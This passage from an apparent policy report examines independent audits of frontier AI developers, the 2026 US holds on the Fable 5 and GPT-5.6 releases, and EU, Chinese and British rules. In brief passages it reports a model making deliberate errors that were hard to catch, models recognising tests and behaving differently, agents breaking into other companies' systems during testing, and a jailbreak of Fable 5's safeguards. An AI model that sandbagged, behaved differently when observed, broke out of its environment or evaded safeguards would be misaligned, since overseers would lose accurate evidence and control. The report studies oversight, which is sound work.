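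By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Apollo Research had anticipated such problems, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it called its right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the deal. That right lets Apollo tell readers when it could not answer a question, but doesn't help it find the answer.

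Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the public has hardly any other way to learn about the first deployment stage. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete, unredacted report. Transluce can also take alarming findings about an unreleased model directly to the committee, which has more power over the company than Transluce does.

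Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise, but gives it credit for choosing good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to. Both points seem fair. They also show how fragile these arrangements are, since a company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can give them less next time.

### Pay and independence

Under Anthropic's conditions, an evaluator can't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, though METR used free computing credits. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. OpenAI covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace.

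Unpaid evaluation is hard to scale, and the consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, charges a fee. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet, so it pays Accenture directly (春夏冬). Experiments with auditors in other industries have shown that this kind of conflict of interest distorts results. The independence of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is also doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

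An evaluator can be too close to a developer without taking its money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. Such ties might be hard to avoid for now, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of them know each other. OpenAI reviews and approves the individuals Transluce sends to assess it. It is reasonable for OpenAI to screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but this gives the company a say in who assesses it.

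### How much an audit can prove

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. An audit's level is higher when the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What it can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
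| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Company-wide risks, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The most complete and best-verified access | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

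METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the first, because METR can look at training and safeguards for itself. The Transluce pilot looks more like the first, since OpenAI selects the tests and models under review.

Auditors in this scheme verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits cover use inside the company, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. An audit alone does not give the auditor power over a release. To turn it into third-party sign-off, someone would have to write a standard that a system can pass or fail, bind the developer to wait for the result, and prevent the developer from looking for a more lenient auditor after a refusal. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard terms of engagement for this purpose, cooling-off periods for people who move between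 auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees public companies' accountants.

A certifier with these powers would still have to rely on the developer's honesty, because only an audit at the fourth level can rule out significant deception, and nobody can carry one out yet. This reliance matters more when a developer needs a certificate before it can sell a product, because it then has a strong reason to hide problems. A developer that invites criticism through a voluntary review has some reason to be open about them.

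Thorough outside reviews also take a long time. METR's study took eleven weeks, and Apollo's is due to take four months. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, needed two months to review the chemical and biological sections of one Anthropic report, with 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating. If every major release had to wait for such thorough reviews, the delay could be longer than the interval between models. Evaluators who already work inside the company could shorten the wait by starting during training.

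An approval can also go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a change to the model or the surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer hold. Under its proposal, audits would combine occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring in between.

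### Certificates for less supervised agents

Most of this work concerns the model, but the final decision about deploying an agent is often about supervision. The certificates that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in 2025 address that decision directly by capping an agent's autonomy. They give the certifier options between approving a product and banning it. For instance, it could certify Mender for work in which customers approve each change, but not for unattended operation.

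This makes the certifier's mistakes less damaging. If the certifier wrongly keeps Mender at the more supervised level, customers lose time on approvals, but Mender still repairs their software. If the certifier wrongly allows unattended operation, it can lower the limit while the product stays on sale, provided the developer runs Mender on its own servers.

But a certificate limits only what Mender may do without asking for approval. A customer who clicks "approve" forty times a day without reading the changes is in effect running the agent unsupervised. Testing the agent would not reveal this, so the certifier would need to study customers as well. It would also have to use observed tests to predict how the agent behaves when nobody is watching.

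### What outsiders can miss

Evaluators depend on developers for most of their data, and full access alone would not show them how to interpret it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to do well on such tests.

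This objection applies to whoever decides, including the developer or a regulator, but it is a particular problem for a certifier because a certificate suggests more certainty than the evidence supports. METR's reviews avoid this problem by assessing the conclusion separately from the quality of the argument, which a pass mark cannot do.

The evidence is weaker still when models recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at it. Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves in it, but Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and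 oversight affects models' behaviour.

An outsider who sees only a model's answers has little chance of noticing this. Access to the model's written reasoning helps, because a model sometimes writes there that it suspects a test. But OpenAI had difficulty catching Astra's deliberate errors, which suggests that the written reasoning may not stay useful. Records of ordinary use inside the company are better evidence, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. If OpenAI does restrict the work to part of one training run, Apollo will lose some of the evidence that is hardest for a model to fake.

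### Audits in legislation

Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), both include requirements for outside audits of AI developers. Other bills would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against a standard.

Requiring an audit does not by itself give a third party the power to approve a release. If the audit is annual, as the outside review in Anthropic's own policy roughly is, the auditor reviews releases that have already happened. An audit before release gives the public more protection, but the developer still decides unless a failed audit stops the release. If failure leads only to a published report or a fine, a rich company can accept the consequence and release the system anyway. Who appoints the auditor also matters, because a legislature can require an audit and still let the developer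 choose and pay a friendly firm.

Licensed verification would address some of this by having a government decide who may act as a certifier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a voluntary version, in which certified developers receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that fails certification could still release its model, but without the protection. This is a strong incentive only for companies that fear losing large claims in court. If several licensed bodies compete for developers' business, each also has a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others, and the government has to notice this and withdraw the licence.

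## The United States government's hold on two AI releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept two leading AI models from the general public, Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13. No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and ten days before the first hold President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any such requirement. The government imposed export controls to stop Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI. Both companies complied but publicly objected.

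### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation. On its first day it rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Its position shifted after April, when Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links this discovery to the June executive order. By early May some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

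CAISI was already testing models under agreements with developers, but it could not block their release. In May it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers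 and officials would choose those partners together.

In the text, the 30 days fall between internal use and access for the first outside partners. News reports often described them as a wait before public release, which is one stage later.

The order is incomplete as a way to control releases because it doesn't state what a developer has to show about a model, who may refuse a release or what happens when the 30 days run out. It creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review took longer. The section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

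Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days, and describes the final order as more favourable to industry. The change alone doesn't prove capture, because 90 days is a long time for models that their makers replace every few months, and a reasonable official might have shortened the window without any pressure.

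The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other government body, and the pause came just before the government began acting on such tests.

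### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, before the voluntary framework existed. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

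At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export controls, the rules on which foreigners may obtain sensitive technology. It had to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

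The directive came after researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Most public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but thought it minor. It found that less capable models already available, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce Fable 5's results from the report. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

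Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this argument, but Amazon and the government could easily check its comparison by running the same tests on the other models. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the hold. Because CAISI's public reports were paused, outsiders had to rely on the company under review for this information.

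Before the release resumed, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for the increase. The earlier 5% is a poor baseline for estimating it, because that figure counts all sessions in which the safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly.

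The security gain may also have been small. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, programmers now face more interruptions even though Opus 4.8 can still answer the blocked requests.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help officials test both. It will tell the government about serious jailbreaks and supply a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Earlier access should reduce the information asymmetry between the company and the government. The computing power is more awkward, because the government would come to depend on equipment from a company it reviews.

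On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it limited all three versions to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Axios and Fortune reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI told Fortune that it shared names and the government gave feedback, while its announcement said only that it had told the government which companies were participating.

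OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month, including in meetings between Altman and the White House in early June. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to vet each customer. OpenAI rated the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical in its own framework, partly because Sol found the beginnings of an attack on two browsers but did not produce a working attack.

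On 8 July, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, citing Axios, that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and discussions with OpenAI executives. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Officials did not publicly name any fault that OpenAI had to fix, so it is hard to tell whether the extra testing found anything.

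| Model | Start of hold | End of hold | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June, three days after release | 1 July, for all users | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June, for some US organisations | 14 for those organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, the planned public launch | 9 July, for all users | 13, except for the approved partners |

Some of this time was unavoidable. Anthropic spent part of its 19 days building and testing the new classifier, and OpenAI had two more weeks of human testing planned when the preview began. But the government was involved with GPT-5.6 in some form for about six weeks, counting the previews, compared with the 30 days in the order.

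### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even the largest firms had seen no details before that meeting, and that people familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

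The White House planned to give details of its AI framework only to participating companies, three sources told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The legal group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. It received 132 pages that disclosed very little, according to Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

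The framework was still unpublished on 13 October 2026. That day, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on a published test, and detailed questions about cyber attacks might help attackers. The order classifies only the process for measuring cyber abilities, not the framework that governs how a company enters the review, what it hands over and how long it waits. Officials could publish that framework without revealing the test questions.

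### The British testers and later releases

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Officials wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A shorter explanation, "Because they're American companies", appears in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

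The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request had threatened the work of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the few sources of evidence independent of both the developer and the US government. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and it publishes findings while CAISI's reports are on hold. A government that controls when other evaluators see a model also partly controls what evidence exists when it makes its own decision.

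Two days before the Telegraph report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which went further than June's voluntary approach. The requirement also addressed a different danger. Both June holds were about people misusing a model, but in several incidents over the summer, AI agents broke into other companies' systems by themselves. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose a break-in of this kind that occurred during safety testing.

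Later releases seem to have depended more on the developers' own decisions. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026), starting with selected cybersecurity and business customers (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI had confirmed the model's Critical cyber rating only two days earlier, so any 30-day government review would have had to start before that confirmation. At the end of September, OpenAI pulled another release over security worries, probably delaying GPT-6.1 (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026).

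In June the government approved which organisations got Mythos 5 back. In November Anthropic opened Fable 5.2 to all users, and organisations could apply to the company for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No government hold on these later releases has become public, but as long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the agencies cleared a model or never reviewed it.

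### Is this licensing?

Several critics think the United States government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the holds and the secret framework amount to a licensing regime. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the list of open questions in October, so the two are not independent assessments. But the libertarian Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the system an "informal" licensing regime.

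The GPT-5.6 case supports them best. OpenAI had a model ready, wanted to release it and waited for the White House to agree. The company called its cooperation voluntary, but chose to cooperate two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline. Officials were also pressing Meta to join the review programme at the time (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The Center for American Progress sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer. That seems plausible, though OpenAI had begun previewing the model before those controls existed and had other reasons to want good relations with the government.

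Fable 5 fits less well because Anthropic released it without asking for permission and the government then pulled it back. In staged-release terms, the government forced a return to an earlier stage. This shows that the government can undo a release, which is a different power from approving one in advance.

The order's text is narrower than the critics suggest when they also say it contradicts what happened ten days later. It disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement under that section, and elsewhere it leaves agencies' existing legal powers, which include export controls, untouched. Just Security, a legal publication, had predicted that courts would quickly stop any permitting system without a basis in statute. The government instead used an existing statute, and the dispute ended in private negotiation. A company losing customers every day may prefer to settle even if it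 expects to win in court.

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company that meets the published conditions can expect approval and can usually appeal a refusal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had that assurance in June. Cato therefore thinks the arrangement may be worse than formal licensing, even though it strongly opposes drug-style approval for AI. "Discretionary hold" would describe the June events more accurately than "licence". Whether the hold has since become a routine requirement for regulatory approval depends on what the unpublished framework contains.

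### The case for acting fast

Officials had reason to move quickly on 12 June. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A report that someone had got past the safeguards was worrying even if the first results were minor, because a later attempt might unlock more of the model's abilities. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

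Wrongly holding Fable 5 back would also have done less harm than wrongly allowing it. Anthropic ran the model on its own servers and could switch it back on within a day of getting permission, while nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. Officials had few other tools because the voluntary framework was still unwritten.

This argument justifies a pause of a few days better than one of 19 days, because it weakens once officials have had time to compare Fable 5 with other models. It also does not explain why the letter gave no details. Sending Anthropic the evidence in writing would have taken the government almost no time and could have helped the company fix the problem sooner.

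Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. As written, the directive did not stop American criminals from using Fable 5, but it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to repair it. It also covered Mythos 5, which the company had deliberately given fewer safeguards and restricted to organisations defending their systems. When Anthropic shut Mythos 5 off for everyone, those defenders lost it for at least two weeks. The hold may therefore have allowed attacks that Mythos 5 would have helped them prevent, though such harm would be hard to detect.

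Advance review might not have caught the problem. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Researchers at another company made the finding that led to the hold. A government that controls releases needs a way to receive such reports after release and judge how serious they are, and in June there was no agreed scale for measuring severity.

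### Arbitrariness, politics and incumbents

The charge of arbitrariness is the best supported. No published standard set out how dangerous a model must be for the government to stop its release, or how safe it must be for the government to allow it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. The government also left GPT-5.5 on the market, though by Anthropic's account that model could do everything the report showed Fable 5 doing. Officials may well have feared what else Fable 5 could do, which would explain the difference in treatment, but they could have published a simple rule against models with Mythos-level abilities and imperfect safeguards.

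Political motives are harder to establish. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and that the administration was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic got an unexplained legal order, while OpenAI got a request and helped choose its first customers. This looks like favouritism, but it could also be explained by timing, since Fable 5 was already public when the government learned of the bypass and had to be recalled, while GPT-5.6 had not yet been released. The hold on OpenAI two weeks later also counts against the idea that the government was simply punishing Anthropic.

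The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. In its more alarming hypothetical examples, a president secretly gives one political party early access before an election, or holds back a model while approving one from a rival company in which his family has invested. Neither is known to have happened, but the government could do either without leaving a public record, and a company that suspected it would have no published standard to cite in its defence. The arrangement therefore carries a serious risk of capture by those in political power, even if capture played no part in June.

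The holds hurt two of the largest developers, but the framework's secrecy may help incumbents like them. Companies at the August meeting can plan their tests and launch dates around the rules, while a smaller developer has to guess whether its next model will count as covered. A wrong guess would hurt developers of open-weight models most, because they can't withdraw a model if officials object after its release.

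Large developers also helped to write the rules. Anthropic reported at the end of June that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. Officials needed the companies' knowledge, and there is no evidence that the result harms the public. But critics can't check whether the framework favours the firms that advised on it without reading it. According to Cato Institute (2026), the White House is withholding details including the evaluation criteria, the covered companies and the trusted partners.

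### Proposals for a lawful process

OpenAI's federal blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory but give the agency no veto. Officials would learn about a model before it reaches the public. OpenAI would keep the release decision, which is consistent with its objection to the customer approvals in June. But a compulsory test without a veto doesn't settle what officials should do about alarming results. They would still be tempted to use export controls or make a request that a company can't comfortably refuse.

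Anthropic protested against the hold, but in the same statement it asked for a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A draft in the Senate also contains a blocking power. A statute of this kind would replace the informal arrangement with open control by regulators. It would carry the usual risks of delay and regulatory capture, but it would also oblige officials to act within written limits.

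The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote by Congress to override the decision. It mentions the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at legislation. Cato would limit any regime to significant risks and subject it to congressional and constitutional checks. Both want the government to give reasons that a company can challenge.

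A time limit would provide much of the needed check on such restrictions. If a restriction lapsed after, say, ten days unless officials presented written evidence, the government could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to answer Anthropic's comparison with other models before extending the hold. Court review would probably have come too late to shorten the 19-day hold by much. It would mainly affect later cases, because officials who expect to defend a decision before a judge have a reason to gather and record evidence first.

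Published criteria would need a way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Fable 5 report would score low on the first of these. The companies drafting the scale would benefit from lenient scores, so a government that adopts it would need its own experts to set the cut-offs.

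NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the June order than most critics are, because the order creates a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A mandatory system would need such a benchmark, and Congress could build on the work already under way. This benchmark measures only cyber abilities, however, so a law that covered biological weapons or loss of control would need further tests. Officials would also have to decide how much of the results to publish.

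## The rules in the European Union, China and Britain

The European Union leaves most release decisions to developers but gives officials strong powers to intervene. China makes companies register a chatbot with the state before they open it to the public. Britain has no law on the subject, and developers voluntarily give its government testers access to new models.

| System | Required before release | Who judges it | What officials can do |
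|---|---|---|---|
| EU: software that ranks job applicants (from December 2027) | The maker's own conformity assessment | The maker | Order it off the market later |
| EU: face recognition that doesn't fully follow official standards (from December 2027) | Assessment by an outside certifier | The certifier | Order it off the market later |
| EU: the largest general-purpose models | Notification and a risk assessment, plus a safety report under the Code of Practice | The developer | Demand access, restrict or recall the model |
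| China: a public chatbot | Security assessment and registration | The company, then the internet regulator | Refuse registration |
| Britain: a frontier model | No AI-specific requirement | The developer | Test it if the developer agrees, and publish |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and the safety parts of some products.

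Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage the software's risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The company's own staff then confirm, without an outside certifier, that the product and the company's quality system meet the requirements, and the company signs a declaration of conformity. *Article 43* prescribes this internal check, set out in Annex VI, for seven of the eight areas of use that the Act lists as high-risk.

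The exception is biometrics, which includes face recognition. If the maker has fully applied the official European standards, it can assess itself or go to a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has approved. If the standards don't exist yet, or the maker has followed only part of them, it must go to a notified body under Annex VII. The people who write the standards therefore have some influence over who decides, because a complete standard lets a company avoid outside review. The maker can normally choose any notified body, as makers of medical devices in Europe do, but for a system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a government authority acts as the notified body.

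None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

Systems already on sale when the rules start will be covered only if their makers later change the design significantly. A company could therefore release its hiring software in November 2027, leave the design alone and avoid the assessment indefinitely. However, makers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

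The amendments also limit the role of certifiers in product safety. If the older law for a product lets the manufacturer certify it, the manufacturer doesn't have to hire a certifier merely because the product contains a high-risk AI component. Certifiers already working under those older laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The product rules start about six months later, so a queue seems likely if many apply late.

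The amended Act has an unusual arrangement for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can dismiss that body at once for doing the job badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but the developer applies to the Commission and apparently can't choose a lenient body itself. Few systems will qualify, because the arrangement excludes regulated products and most other high-risk uses need no outside assessment. An example might be a face-recognition product that OpenAI built on one of its own models.

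A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes from a system's continued learning don't count if the maker described them in advance. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough certifiers. A shortage of certifiers could therefore keep self-assessment in place even where it works poorly.

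### The largest models in the EU

A general-purpose model falls under the Act's strictest model rules if it could pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, so the duty can start during training. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate models that developers have not reported.

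The developer assesses the risks, reduces them and decides when to release the model. Its notification is not an application for permission. Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. Those that signed its safety chapter also write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally before release, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. The developer can go ahead with the release if the AI Office doesn't reply.

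OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. The company weighs how likely and how severe the remaining harm is, adds a safety margin and decides whether to accept the risk. Staff record the reasons for the decision and the foreseeable conditions that could invalidate them. For harmful manipulation, one of the risks the framework covers, OpenAI is still working out how to assess a model, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A signatory can therefore release a model before it has finished developing its method for assessing one of the listed risks.

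The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff question developers and ask for improvements. If these fail, it can require information and access to a model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it can also request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing information or blocking an evaluation is itself punishable.

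*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the machines that run it and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission does not need the developer's consent for any of this, whereas METR's access at Anthropic depended on Anthropic's consent.

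The same regulation comes close to giving the Commission a veto before release. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates. To do so, it needs a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. It might therefore be unable to block a dangerous model whose developer followed all the rules. But the need for a finding forces officials to name a legal breach, which the US government didn't have to do when it stopped Fable 5.

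Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models in the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. That appears to conflict with the text of Article 93 and the new regulation. His other objection, that a restriction may achieve little if the model remains available on the internet, is stronger. Although a developer can block European customers from a model on its own servers, the Commission can't recall published weights.

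The AI Office may not have enough experts. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They have to follow many developers, each of which may release several models a year. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. Since August the Commission has been able to demand such access, but it still needs experts who can use it.

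The Commission also faces political pressure. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. If the Commission expects tariffs in return for a recall, it may hesitate to order one, even when its own testers think the model is dangerous.

### The dispute over testing before release

The Act's first major test concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during the companies' own testing. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, MLex reported.

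OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models.

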